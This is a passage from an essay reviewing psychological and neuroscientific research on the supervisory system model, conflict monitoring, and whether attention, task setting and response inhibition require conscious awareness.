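The supervisor also has drawbacks. It is slow, and it makes actions run one at a time when they might otherwise have run simultaneously. By strongly favouring some schemas, it also reduces the influence of small cues in the surroundings that normally help guide a skilled movement. This could be why, as Bryson mentioned, attending to the details can spoil a musician's accuracy. The model may also explain why practice makes supervision unnecessary. New schemas are small, and their trigger conditions match the situation badly,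 so the supervisor must keep intervening. After practice, one schema covers a long stretch of behaviour, and its trigger conditions match the situation well.

Norman and Shallice acknowledge that the list came from introspection, so it records when people feel they have to concentrate. To show that a separate mechanism is at work in these situations, psychologists would have to find people with damage to that mechanism but largely intact routine behaviour.

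### Damage to the frontal lobes

Norman and Shallice thought that some patients with damage to the front part of the frontal lobes were such people. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had described these patients as bad at planning. Given a problem, they tended to skip working out what the situation was.

Two tests require people to override a habit. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, people sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and later have to switch to another, such as shape. Patients with frontal damage often keep sorting by the old feature even when the experimenter tells them they are wrong. In the Stroop test, people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as the word "red" in green ink, and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is such a strong habit that everyone finds this hard. In a 1974 study that Norman and Shallice cite, patients with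 frontal damage did worse on this test than any other group.

These patients can also be very distractible, which seems to be the opposite problem. The model explains how the same damage can cause both. Without a supervisor, behaviour depends only on triggers and inhibition. If one schema is well ahead, as at 0.7 against 0.4, the others can't displace it, and the patient gets stuck. If several are almost level, a small change in the surroundings can put a different one in front, and the patient keeps switching between them. Norman and Shallice note that animals with similar damage show both problems.

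I find this the most persuasive evidence for the model, though Norman and Shallice were explaining results other researchers had already found. It also doesn't show that the frontal lobes contain a single supervisor. Planning, switching and resisting a habit might depend on different mechanisms that lie close together and are often damaged at the same time.

A patient who sorts by colour can evidently still see the colours and hear the experimenter say "wrong". At most, this shows that a person can have experiences and still lack much of the supervisor's control. The argument needs an example of the reverse, a supervisor that works without experience, which these patients don't provide.

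### What the model assumes about consciousness

Norman and Shallice call action under the supervisor "deliberate conscious control", but they don't say that consciousness is the supervisor or that the supervisor needs it. They expressly decline to discuss how consciousness corresponds to the mechanisms in their model. They make assumptions only about access consciousness, namely that the supervisor can access information about which schemas have been selected and that people use this information when they reflect on what they are doing.

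They wanted to explain how acting feels, and they used reports of experience as evidence. In reaction-time experiments published in 1905, the psychologist Narziss Ach found that people were at first aware, before each response, that they ought to make it. After a few trials this awareness disappeared unless they had prepared badly, but they still felt that the response followed from their intention. In the model, the supervisor activated the right schema in advance, and the signal then triggered it without further help.

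But some conscious actions need no supervisor while they are going on. A tennis player can give all her attention to her opponent and still be fully aware of hitting the ball, though she makes no attempt to control the stroke. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything outside a person's awareness can activate the supervisor.

Both sides can accept this model. Someone who follows James can say that the −0.2 and the +0.3 are the driver's felt effort to remember the milk, and that this feeling changes the numbers. A defender of the unconscious supervisor can say that the numbers would have the same effect if she felt nothing. The model doesn't support step (3), but it supports part of step (2), because a machine could plainly raise and lower activation values. Andronache and Scheutz, in *Contention Scheduling*, examine the routine part of the system as a way for robots to select actions.

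### Is the supervisor a little person in the head?

We could say that a woman resists a habit because something inside her notices the habit, remembers the milk and pushes the right way at the right time. But then we seem to have put a second woman inside the first, and we would have to explain how the second one does it. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus. The objection is especially serious for the argument about experience, because if the supervisor needs all the abilities of a person, we have no reason to think it could do without a person's experience.

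Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that most theories of control, including Norman and Shallice's, described what control does when it intervenes but not how the system detects that it should. This gap leaves a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. The researchers wanted a mechanical account of what triggers control, adjusts its strength and withdraws it as a task becomes easier.

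Their answer is conflict. Control exists largely to stop processes from interfering with each other, so interference is a sign that there is too little of it. They define conflict as the activation of incompatible responses at the same time. For two responses that inhibit each other, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, their measure is proportional to

*a*₁ × *a*₂.

Conflict is zero if either response is inactive and greatest when both are fully active. In the invented example, activations of 0.7 and 0.4 give a conflict of 0.28. If the thought of the shop had never come up, and its schema had an activation of 0, the conflict would be zero and no control would be needed.

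Botvinick and colleagues then let conflict set the strength of control. If *E*(*t*) is the conflict on one trial of an experiment and *C*(*t*) is the strength of control on that trial, control on the next trial is

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β),

where α and β set the scale and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level carries over. To take invented values again, let λ be 0.5, α be 1 and β be 0. If control stands at 0.4 and a trial produces a conflict of 0.8, control rises to 0.6. If the next trial produces a conflict of only 0.2, control falls back to 0.4. No part of this loop has to understand the task.

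They tested the loop by adding it to simulations that other researchers had published. In one task, people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and try to ignore the symbols on either side, which may call for the same response or the opposite one. People handle a misleading row better if the row before it was also misleading. They are also slower on a helpful row after a misleading one, presumably because they are now ignoring neighbours that would have helped them. The simulation reproduced this pattern. The same loop also reproduced the findings that people have less trouble with the Stroop test when mismatched words are common, and that they become slower and more accurate just after a mistake. A mistake produces conflict because the correct response is often still building up while the person is making the wrong one.

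Brain scans also provide evidence. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict. In one experiment, it was more active during a misleading row if the row before had been helpful, when control is weak and conflict high. If the area exerted control, it should have been most active when control was strong. *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control*, a Stroop study published in 2004, found that conflict-related activity there predicted both greater activity in the prefrontal cortex and adjustments in behaviour. We would expect this if a conflict signal triggered control, but such a prediction doesn't prove that one caused the other. Researchers have also disagreed about whether one such loop handles every kind of conflict or several loops each handle a different kind.

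So the supervisor doesn't need an inner person to decide when it should act or how strongly. But the amount of conflict doesn't determine which response the supervisor should support. The product *a*₁ × *a*₂ is the same whichever response is right, so the conflict at the junction would be just as great if the driver had meant to go home and the shop were the distraction. In the Stroop simulation, the control units favour naming the colour because that is the task, and some part of the driver's control system must likewise store the driver's goal.

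Norman and Shallice's account has the same gap. They accept the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's suggestion that a willed act requires a "mandated decision", which means knowing that one is to bring about a certain end, and they say that the supervisor doesn't act until it has this mandate. For simple errands the gap is easy to fill. The driver saw an empty bottle at breakfast, which left a goal in her memory, and the sight of the junction revived it. A stored goal, like a shopping list, is not a little person inside her head.

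Comparing options is half of what step (2) requires of a supervisor, but the model explains it much less well than it explains how the driver remembers the milk. Contention scheduling can't combine information from several schemas, so the supervisor has to do this when the driver deliberately chooses between a longer road and one that may flood. It may also have to build a new schema from old ones. Norman and Shallice infer from the range of things people can do that mechanisms for this must exist, but they don't describe them. That doesn't make the mechanisms a homunculus, since an unexplained process may still be simple.

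### Simulating a cup of coffee

For twenty years even the routine part of the model existed only in words, so nobody could be sure that it worked. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned it into a computer program that simulates making a cup of instant coffee. The program has 22 schemas and a breakfast tray with 13 objects. Activations run from 0 to 1, so the 1.1 in the example above would be impossible here. The selection threshold is 0.6. Each schema's activation depends on the larger schema above it, the objects in front of it, its competitors, its current level and a little random noise.

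In a typical run, the program picks up a packet of coffee, tears it open, pours the coffee into the mug and puts the packet down. It then adds a spoonful of sugar, opens the milk and pours some in. Competition produces only some of this order, because Cooper and Shallice built in constraints such as emptying a packet before discarding it. Whether sugar or milk comes first varies from run to run, as does whether the sugar comes from the bowl or a packet. The program works over a surprisingly wide range of thresholds, from about 0.5 to 0.95. Below that range, schemas take control before the competition has settled, and above it they often fail to take control at all.

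The program makes the kinds of mistakes people make when Cooper and Shallice change its settings. If the objects on the tray have too much influence compared with the larger schemas, it handles objects for no purpose. If schemas keep themselves active too strongly, it repeats steps. With larger changes, it behaves rather like patients whose everyday actions have become disorganised after brain damage. One of these patients, known as HH, had damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, and researchers filmed him at 28 breakfasts. He put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, although he recognised objects without difficulty.

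This success creates a problem for the idea of a separate supervisor. Shallice had earlier explained slips and disorganised behaviour as the result of losing supervisory control. But making coffee is a routine, and contention scheduling is supposed to manage routines on its own. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, who studied HH, objected that such errors could come from weakened control within the routine system, with no separate supervisor involved. The simulation at least partly supports their objection, since it produces the errors when only the settings of contention scheduling change. The site of the damage doesn't settle the question either. Cooper (2002) notes in *Order and disorder in everyday action* that some patients who make errors in everyday tasks have damage further back, on the left side of the brain. The case for a separate supervisor therefore rests more on evidence from new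 tasks and tests like card sorting than on errors like putting oatmeal in coffee.

In 2004 Matthew Botvinick, who had led the work on conflict, and David Plaut published a rival simulation of making coffee and tea. It is a neural network that has no explicit schemas and learns from examples of the whole task. At each step it takes in visual input and its own previous internal state, and produces the next action. No part of it represents "add sugar" as a schema would, and information about its progress through the task is spread across many units. When Botvinick and Plaut disturbed the activity of these units slightly, the network made slips like those of healthy people. When they disturbed it more, the network's behaviour broke down in ways that resembled the patients'.

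If people's routines are like this, there may be no separate number for "drive home" from which a supervisor could subtract 0.2. The supervisor would have to act on the network in some other way, perhaps by adding an input that represents the goal and shifts the whole pattern towards the shop. It would still be a supervisor in the argument's sense.

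## Whether directing attention requires awareness in humans

Norman and Shallice left it to later researchers to test whether anything outside a person's awareness can activate the supervisor. Psychologists have mostly approached this question by studying attention. They show people something too faint or too quickly covered by something else to be seen, and look for signs that people attended to it anyway.

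People can attend to things without being aware of them. If they could not, that would fit equally well with the views of James, who thought that consciousness does the selecting, and Velmans, who thought that attention does the selecting and experience results from it.

### Attending to what one does not see

Many of the experiments use a method that the psychologist Michael Posner developed. A person keeps her eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target will probably appear. She then responds to the target as fast as she can. People respond faster when the cue is right. Because their eyes stay still, the time they save measures the benefit of attending to the right place.

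Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) tested this with GY, a man with blindsight who had lost the right half of his visual field through brain damage. They timed how long he took to judge the orientation of targets in his blind field. He was faster when a cue had shown him where to expect the target, and no less accurate, so he was not just guessing sooner. Yet he was not aware of the targets.

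GY is one patient with an unusual brain. In *Attended but unseen*, Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood used coloured discs to test whether the same is true of four people with normal sight. On the crucial trials, a red disc and a green disc appeared briefly, one above the centre of the screen and one below. A moment later, a ring appeared around the place where each disc had been. Both rings were the same colour, and participants pressed a button to report which colour it was.

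A ring that closely surrounds a disc and appears just after it can stop people from seeing the disc, an effect called metacontrast masking. The hidden disc still speeds up the response to the ring if their colours match and slows it down if they don't. In one experiment, researchers showed two discs, one that matched the rings and one that didn't, so that the two effects opposed each other. They then used an arrow to direct attention to one of the discs. All four participants responded faster when the arrow pointed to the matching disc. The rings were identical, so the arrow could not have helped participants respond to them and must have increased the effect of the disc it pointed to.

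Afterwards the researchers asked the four participants what had been on the screen, starting with open questions and ending by asking directly about coloured discs. Nobody reported seeing any, and all four were astonished when the researchers replayed the displays at a tenth of the speed. Because they might have seen the discs briefly and forgotten them, each participant also did 1,400 trials in which they had to say which of two displays had contained discs. None did better than chance.

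This is strong evidence that people can attend to a thing without becoming aware of it. The attention was also top-down, since people followed the arrow to do the task. But they saw the arrow, knew what the task was, could see the part of the screen they were attending to, and were unaware only of the disc.

Unseen things can also attract attention by themselves. *Attention and consciousness* (Koch and Tsuchiya, 2007) describes an experiment in which pictures of nudes drew people's attention even though a flickering pattern in front of the other eye made them invisible. For heterosexual people, only nudes of the opposite sex had this effect. Cues in GY's blind field also drew his attention, and he responded faster after them.

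### Awareness with little attention

Koch and Tsuchiya believe that the separation also works the other way, because people can be aware of things to which they give almost no top-down attention. They rely largely on experiments in which people do a hard task at the centre of the screen while an image flashes at the edge. People can still tell whether a scene at the edge contains an animal, or whether a face is male or female. They say they see these things, though often indistinctly, and they can be confident in their answers. Yet they cannot tell a disc that is red on the left and green on the right from its mirror image, which seems a much simpler task.

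The central task may not use up all of a person's attention, however. Koch and Tsuchiya admit that some attention could reach the edge of the screen, so they write of awareness in the "near absence" of attention. Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012), in *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that awareness requires attention, but attention can occur without awareness. Tsuchiya, Block and Koch (2012) disagreed in a reply, *Top-down attention and consciousness*.

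The dispute has continued, partly because "attention" can mean so many things. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, side with Cohen and colleagues, but they claim only that awareness requires some form of attention, which may be automatic. Dreams seem to be a counterexample, because a dreamer has vivid experiences and no task to attend to. Lopez and Montemayor reply that attention need not involve a task, and that in dreams it may turn inwards and become diffuse. Counting more kinds of processing as attention makes their claim easier to defend, because it is harder to find an experience without any. But it also makes the claim less relevant to the goal-directed attention that consciousness is supposed to direct.

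Neither side in this dispute claims that a person must be aware of something before she can attend to it. If Cohen and colleagues are right, awareness of a thing depends on attending to it first. Awareness could still help her afterwards to keep her attention on the thing or take it away.

### Seen and unseen cues

When a person notices a dripping tap, she can decide to ignore it. If the tap distracts her without her noticing, it isn't obvious how she could make that decision. So although unnoticed things can attract attention, people may be less able to control their attention to them.

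In 1997, P. A. McCormick tested whether people need to be aware of a cue to direct their attention away from it. The cue appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and people knew that the target would usually appear on the opposite side, so their best strategy was to look for it there. According to Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, people who reported seeing the cue identified the target faster when it was opposite the cue. When they had not seen the cue, they were faster if the target was in the same place as the cue. The unseen cue had captured their attention, and they had not redirected it to the other side.

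GY showed a similar failure in a study by Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey that Thorat and Chopra also discuss. The researchers asked him to name the location where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. He could do this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to name the location where it had appeared. He made this mistake more often as the pattern became stronger.

Some evidence counts against a simple rule that only seen cues can send attention elsewhere. In the earliest attention experiment with GY, cues in his blind field could direct his attention to a second place, whether or not he had any feeling that a cue had occurred. A habit learned over many trials might produce such a shift without any strategy, but an unseen cue can still do more than pull attention towards itself.

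### Why the information has to match

Experiments on awareness usually keep people from seeing something by making it fainter, briefer or harder to pick out. If people then use it less well, the reason may be that their brains had less information about it, rather than that they were unaware of it.

A weakness of McCormick's experiment is that he neither measured nor matched how much people's brains had registered about the location of seen and unseen cues. To send attention to the side opposite a cue, the brain needs a fairly good record of where the cue was, and that record may have been better when people reported seeing the cue. GY's results have the same problem. When he only had to say where the pattern was, he was right 95 per cent of the time in his normal field but 64 per cent in his blind field.

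Using the same cue on every trial does not solve the problem, because the brain's response to an identical cue varies from one moment to the next. In an experiment by Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues, every cue lasted 17 milliseconds, and people had to respond to the side opposite the cue. They did better than chance when they were more aware of the cue and worse than chance when they were unaware of it. When researchers sort trials by whether people saw the cue, they may also be sorting them by how strongly the brain responded.

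Thorat and Chopra therefore ask a stricter question. Does awareness of some content *X*, such as the location of a cue, change how a person uses *X* in some process *Y*, such as steering attention, when the person has about the same information about *X* either way? They accept two kinds of evidence. The first comes from matching people's performance on a direct test of *X*, for example so that they guess the location of an unseen cue as accurately as they report the location of a seen one. The second is a pattern of results that weaker information about *X* would not easily explain.

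The same requirement applies to people who think awareness adds nothing. When an unseen disc speeds up a response, we learn that the brain can use the disc's colour without awareness, but not that it can use the colour in every way it would if the person had seen the disc.

### A large difference between unequal signals

In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025) tested whether 27 people could redirect their attention to an unseen shape that appeared in an unexpected place.

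Each trial began with a visible cue, either a circle or a diamond, and people had to look for the same shape. A letter inside the cue, L or R, indicated which side of the screen the shape would probably be on. Then a circle and a diamond appeared on opposite sides, each at one of three heights, and people had to remember the height of the shape they were looking for. A few seconds later a line appeared at the height of one of the two shapes, and they said whether it matched the height they had to remember. On a minority of trials the shape appeared on the opposite side from the one indicated, so they had to shift their attention there to do well.

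The researchers measured performance by *d*′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well a person can tell two situations apart regardless of whether she tends to say yes or no. Let *H* be the proportion of trials on which she says yes when the line is at the right height, and *F* the proportion on which she says yes when it isn't. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If she says yes to 84 per cent of the right heights and 16 per cent of the wrong ones, *d*′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. If she says yes equally often to both, *d*′ is 0, because her answers carry no information about the shape.

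The table gives the average *d*′ in each condition. The percentages are converted from *d*′ and show how often someone with that *d*′ and no bias towards yes or no would be right.

| | Cue gave the correct side | Cue gave the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the shapes clearly | 3.19 (94%) | 2.32 (88%) |
| People saw no shapes | 0.15 (53%) | −0.07 (49%) |

When people saw the shapes, they did worse after a wrong cue but still did very well. When they did not see the shapes, they did slightly better than chance after a correct cue and no better than chance after a wrong one. Pedale and colleagues conclude that people could not redirect their attention on the basis of something they did not see.

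But the seen and unseen shapes were very different signals. The researchers showed the seen shapes to each person's dominant eye for a second. They showed the unseen ones to the other eye for half a second, in a grey close to the background's, while coloured patterns flashed in front of the dominant eye. If a person reported seeing something on three or more of ten trials with unseen shapes, the researchers made the shapes fainter. Even with a correct cue, people got so little information from these shapes that they were right only about 53 per cent of the time.

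With a score that low, a wrong cue could do little harm. For seen shapes, *d*′ after a wrong cue was about 73 per cent of its value after a correct one. If unseen shapes had lost the same proportion, their *d*′ would have fallen from 0.15 to about 0.11. With 27 people whose scores varied as much as these did, the average had to be about 0.14 to count as better than chance. So this experiment could easily have missed it if people had kept the same share of their ability to redirect attention. The actual figure, −0.07, was lower than 0.11, which somewhat supports Pedale and colleagues' conclusion. But the evidence that unseen performance fell at all is also modest. The difference between 0.15 and −0.07 was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall, but would not have been on the usual two-sided test.

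The brain scans are also hard to interpret. Two frontal brain areas associated with control were slightly more active when an unseen shape was present on the cued side than when there was no shape. This would suggest that unseen things can engage control processes without shifting attention, but Pedale and colleagues warn that these results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

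### When a weaker distraction does more harm

Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe (2006), in *Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor*, found that movement too weak for people to see disrupted a task more than movement they could see. This is the best evidence for a link between awareness and control.

People watched a rapid stream of letters at the centre of a screen and had to identify the two digits in it while irrelevant dots moved in the background. On some trials the dots all moved at random, and on others a certain percentage, called the coherence, moved in the same direction. Thorat and Chopra report that people did relatively well at 0 per cent coherence and much worse at 5 per cent. Performance then improved as coherence rose, and by 20 per cent the dots no longer detectably impaired it.

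In a separate test, people could not tell the direction of the dots better than chance at 5 per cent coherence, though they could at the higher levels. They might still have seen that the dots were moving together, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, with almost the same display, people reported no coherent movement at 5 per cent and could not detect it above chance.

Unseen movement distracted people more than seen movement did, which we would not expect if the only difference were that people had less information about unseen movement. When Tsushima and colleagues made the dots fainter, people needed a higher coherence to tell their direction, and the coherence that caused the most disruption rose as well. The disruption was therefore greatest when the movement was just too weak for people to tell its direction, not at 5 per cent coherence in particular.

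Brain scans suggested a reason. Around 5 per cent coherence, an area of the visual cortex that responds to movement was most active, while the lateral prefrontal cortex was fairly inactive. At higher coherence, the prefrontal area became more active and the visual area less so. Tsushima and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex suppresses distracting movement, but only when the movement is strong enough to trigger the suppression.

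This proposal also shows why the experiment does not establish that awareness suppresses distractions. In a hypothetical system, a distraction of strength *s* does *s* units of harm, but if *s* is above 10, a control process switches on and removes 90 per cent of the harm. A distraction of strength 5 then does 5 units of harm and one of strength 20 does only 2. The weaker distraction does more harm, although the description of the system doesn't include awareness. In people, awareness might begin at about the same strength as the suppression because one causes the other, or because both depend on the signal becoming strong enough to spread through the brain. Thorat and Chopra make this point themselves. A reversal rules out the idea that more information always has more effect, but a stronger signal may still switch on the control process.

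### Steadier attention to seen things

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's laboratory has studied control differently, by measuring how attention changes over time. Webb, Kean and Graziano, in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, flashed a white spot on one side of the screen for about 50 milliseconds. A ring meant to hide the spot followed either immediately or 50 milliseconds later. People reported seeing the spot on 30 per cent of trials with the immediate ring and 80 per cent with the later one. The researchers measured how much attention the spot had drawn at five moments between about 165 and 590 milliseconds after it appeared, by comparing how fast people responded to targets on the same side and on the other side.

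On average, the spot did not draw significantly more attention in one kind of trial than in the other. But attention stayed fairly level after the later ring and varied a good deal after the immediate one. At about 270 milliseconds, attention was greater on the trials in which people mostly had not seen the spot. Webb and colleagues argue that a difference in signal strength cannot explain these results, because a stronger signal would have drawn more attention.

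Two further experiments found other differences. When something irrelevant catches a person's attention, she normally avoids that place briefly afterwards, which helps her look elsewhere. When people did not see the spot, this avoidance was weaker, and the spot's brightness against its background affected their attention more. Both results fit the idea that attention to unseen things depends more on the stimulus and less on the person's goals. Webb and colleagues expected this because *The attention schema theory* holds that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention and helps control it, much as knowing where one's arm is helps one move it.

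The evidence for unsteady attention is indirect. The researchers tested a different group of 15 people at each of the five moments, so they never saw any one person's attention waver. Differences between the groups can't fully explain the result, since the same groups gave steady results when they mostly saw the spot. But besides preventing awareness, the immediate ring may interrupt the brain's processing of the spot partway, which might change the pattern over time as well as weaken the effect. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their predictions does not prove the theory.

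Thorat and Chopra also cite a study by Zhicheng Lin and Scott Murray in which a cue kept appearing in the same place. Visible cues stopped helping people respond there, and when the researchers removed the cues, people showed a bias against that place, apparently because they had learned to suppress it. Invisible cues continued to draw attention. But the visible and invisible cues again differed physically, and some people in the invisible group may have been slightly aware of the cues.

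### The overall pattern

Thorat and Chopra searched the literature for experiments that met their requirement and found very few. The evidence they found links awareness most clearly to control over attention. Narrower evidence, mainly from how GY placed bets, also links it to judging the accuracy of one's own perceptions. They consider findings about correcting errors, and a few other effects, less secure.

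They also looked for abilities that people keep without awareness. The main example is an experiment by André Keizer and colleagues on whether the brain links a pattern's orientation to its location. People saw two striped patterns in succession and responded to the orientation of the second. If the brain had linked the first pattern's orientation and location, repeating only one of them should cause a conflict and slow the response. Responses slowed by 8.6 milliseconds when people could see the first pattern and 5.8 milliseconds when they could not, with no significant difference between these delays. So the brain can apparently combine two pieces of information about a thing, hold on to them briefly and retrieve them later without awareness of the thing.

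This suggests that lack of awareness does not weaken everything equally, which makes the link with attentional control more interesting. But the evidence for each part of the pattern is thin. Of the attention experiments, Thorat and Chopra count only Tsushima and colleagues' as primary evidence and call the others supporting. The finding about linked features comes from a single type of experiment, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. Thorat and Chopra found studies by following citations from known papers, so they may have missed some. Researchers have also tested some abilities far more often than others.

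The pattern of results could also understate what awareness contributes, because most of the experiments test single responses within a second or two. Being slightly better at ignoring distractions might help a driver very little at any one moment but a great deal over a long journey.

### From human brains to other controllers

The evidence suggests that people can attend to a thing without being aware of it, even in pursuit of a goal. But they seem better at ignoring, avoiding or working against a thing when they are aware of it. It is uncertain whether awareness itself makes them better, because the brain processes that produce awareness may also give the control system what it needs.

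If future experiments match the information much more carefully and people still control their attention better when they are aware of things, that would be important evidence about human brains. But the experiments would still not separate experience from access, because both report and detection tests depend on access. When a person can report a moving pattern, information about it has reached the systems she uses for speaking and following instructions, so it would not be surprising if it had also reached the system that controls her attention. Even if two signals allow equally good guesses, one might reach many parts of the brain and the other only the part that guesses, so matching the information does not ensure that it is equally available.

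Any controller needs some information about what it controls, so a system built to suppress distractions would need a way to register them. It could not suppress a distraction that was too weak to register, and it might then behave as people did with the dots at 5 per cent coherence. We could describe this failure completely without deciding whether the system had any experience.

The human results also concern only one design, the human brain. Evolution may have built it so that a signal becomes conscious on its way to the control system, or as it arrives. A machine could send signals to its controller by a route that doesn't make them conscious. Ruling this out would require an argument that any signal capable of guiding control must be conscious, and experiments on people cannot provide one.

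The same caution applies to using these experiments as evidence *for* an unconscious supervisor. Kentridge and colleagues' participants directed their attention to discs that they never saw, but they were awake, had understood the instructions and were following a visible arrow. GY was also conscious and doing what an experimenter had asked. In each experiment, the person was unaware of one item but aware of much else, including the task. The experiments therefore show that a supervisor can act on something outside awareness, but not that one can work in a system that has no experience at all.

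## Whether deliberate choice requires awareness in humans

When the driver chose the hill, she decided to find a new route, weighed two roads, turned the wheel and kept out of her old lane. Later she may have wondered whether she had chosen well. People are usually aware of doing these things, but they might do some of them just as well without awareness. Psychologists have tested them one at a time, often with hidden stimuli like those in the attention experiments.

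### Setting a task

Someone who starts looking for a new route notices street signs that she ignored a minute before. Psychologists call this prepared state a task set, and in the supervisor model, the supervisor puts a new one in place. Many psychologists have thought that putting a new task set in place also requires consciousness. Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012), in *Consciousness and cognitive control*, cite Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who argued in 2001 that people can carry out routine actions without consciousness but need it for cognitive control. If so, an unseen stimulus should not change how a person handles what comes next.

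Lau and Passingham (2007), in *Unconscious Activation of the Cognitive Control System in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, tested this by hiding an instruction. People judged either whether a word had two syllables or whether it named something concrete. A diamond or a square just before the word indicated which judgment to make. The hidden instruction was a smaller diamond or square that appeared before this cue for about 33 milliseconds. On some trials, it stood for the other task.

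The visible shape hid the smaller one by metacontrast, the effect that hid the coloured discs in the attention experiments. With these shapes, the effect was stronger when the delay between them was longer. Leonard and Chiu report in *What You Set Is Not What You See* that people could see the smaller shape fairly well when it came 16 milliseconds before the visible one, but could not tell a diamond from a square when it came 83 milliseconds before. Lau and Passingham scanned twelve people and left out two who, contrary to plan, saw the small shapes better at the longer delay.

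When the hidden shape stood for the wrong task, people were slower and less accurate. Brain areas used for the instructed task became less active, and those used for the other task became more active. This suggests that people had begun to prepare the wrong task and were not merely distracted. According to Leonard and Chiu, the small shapes impaired performance only when people could not see them. In *Not-so-deliberate*, Courtney took this to mean that influences we are unaware of can affect us more than those we can consciously reject.

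That may be true, but the unseen shapes also came 67 milliseconds earlier than the visible ones, and that extra time might have let them affect people's preparation more, whether or not anyone saw them. The experiment is better evidence for a simpler claim, that a shape people can't identify can push them towards a task.

But the small shapes looked like the visible ones, so a misleading shape might only have made the real instruction harder to recognise. Kunde and colleagues describe two experiments that count against this explanation. In one, Uwe Mattler used several different-looking cues for the same task, and hidden cues still helped when they stood for the right task. In the other, Heiko Reuss and colleagues sometimes hid the instruction altogether and let people choose between two tasks, such as judging whether a digit was odd or even and judging whether it was large or small. People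 tended to choose the task that the hidden cue stood for.

In a weak sense, an unseen signal can determine what a person chooses to do. Rahnev et al. (2012) found that moving dots outside the focus of people's attention also influenced which task they prepared. *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* reports that the effect of unseen signals can carry over to a task people had not trained on.

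But people in these experiments had usually learned both tasks beforehand and only had to retrieve one of them. In *Unconscious vision and executive control*, Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) distinguish this from putting together a new task set, and find little clear evidence that unseen stimuli can make people do that. A sign that a driver never noticed might lead her to take one of two familiar routes, but nobody has used hidden signals to get a person to do anything like working out a new route through unfamiliar streets.

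The most promising exceptions are experiments on goals. In one that Ansorge and colleagues discuss, people pushed a joystick harder after a hidden picture of a euro coin than after one of a cent. But the experiment mixed visible and hidden coins, so people may have learned to push hard when they saw a euro. In another experiment, hidden pictures influenced how much people drank, but mostly if they were already thirsty. Both results suggest that an unseen stimulus can strengthen a goal the person already has.

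### Stopping a response

Simon van Gaal and his colleagues in Amsterdam asked whether an unseen signal can also make people hold back. In an experiment published in 2008, students had to press a button as soon as a black ring appeared, unless a grey circle came just before it. They saw the circle and held back on most trials when it came 83 milliseconds before the ring, but when it came 17 milliseconds before, the ring kept them from seeing it.

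The fifteen students held back slightly more often after a hidden circle than after no circle, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.043). Stronger evidence came from fifteen others, for whom the grey circle had no meaning. They responded faster after a hidden circle, as people often do when something flashes just before a target. The students for whom it meant "don't press" did not clearly speed up. Since both groups were shown the same display, the difference must have come from what the circle meant to them.

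Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues, in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, had people press a button according to the direction of an arrow, but cancel the press if the word "stop" followed. When people could see the word, they cancelled the press on about 54 per cent of trials. When strings of letters hid it, they rarely stopped but did slow down. Both the visible and the hidden word produced an early electrical response over the front of the brain, which the researchers link to the start of inhibiting the movement. A later response was much weaker and shorter when the word was hidden.

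*Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010), a brain-scanning experiment by the same group, found that unseen signals not to respond could activate two frontal areas involved in stopping. The more active the whole network was, the more people slowed down. One would expect a supervisor in the brain to use these areas, so at least part of its work can begin without awareness of the signal that triggers it.

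The slowing is small. *The Divergent Effects of Fear and Disgust on Inhibitory Control* reports a later experiment with hidden signals, in which people took 475 milliseconds to respond after a hidden "no-go" shape and 466 after a hidden "go" shape. This 9-millisecond difference was fairly consistent from person to person, but such a slight delay is a much weaker effect than stopping the response.

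### Whether people missed the signals

All this depends on people having been unaware of the signals, and researchers have found problems with how experimenters checked. Experimenters usually mix clear and hidden signals in the main task, then test awareness with hidden signals only. Lin and Murray (2014), in *Priming of awareness or how not to measure visual awareness*, suspected that seeing clear shapes helps people make out faint ones. They reran van Gaal's 2010 design with sixteen people and tested awareness both ways. People named the shape correctly 54.1 per cent of the time with hidden shapes alone, against 50 per cent for guessing, and 61.8 per cent of the time when clear shapes were mixed in, as in the main task.

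People who were better at naming the hidden shapes also showed a larger stopping effect (*r* = 0.53), so some of what looked like unconscious control probably involved partial awareness. In another experiment, Lin and Murray found that nine of 25 people did badly even on shapes that were easy to see. Low scores on an awareness test can therefore mean either that people didn't see the shapes or that they weren't trying. Lin and Murray still accept that unconscious control exists, because other studies measured awareness more carefully.

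In 2022 Sascha Meyen and colleagues pointed to a more general mistake. A difference in average response times can be statistically reliable even if each response carries almost no information about the hidden signal. If a person's responses typically vary by 75 milliseconds from trial to trial (an invented but plausible figure), the 9-millisecond difference above would let someone guess the hidden shape from her response times correctly about 52 per cent of the time. In the awareness test for that experiment, people were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which the researchers counted as chance. So people's response times may have carried no more information about the shapes than their answers in the awareness test did.

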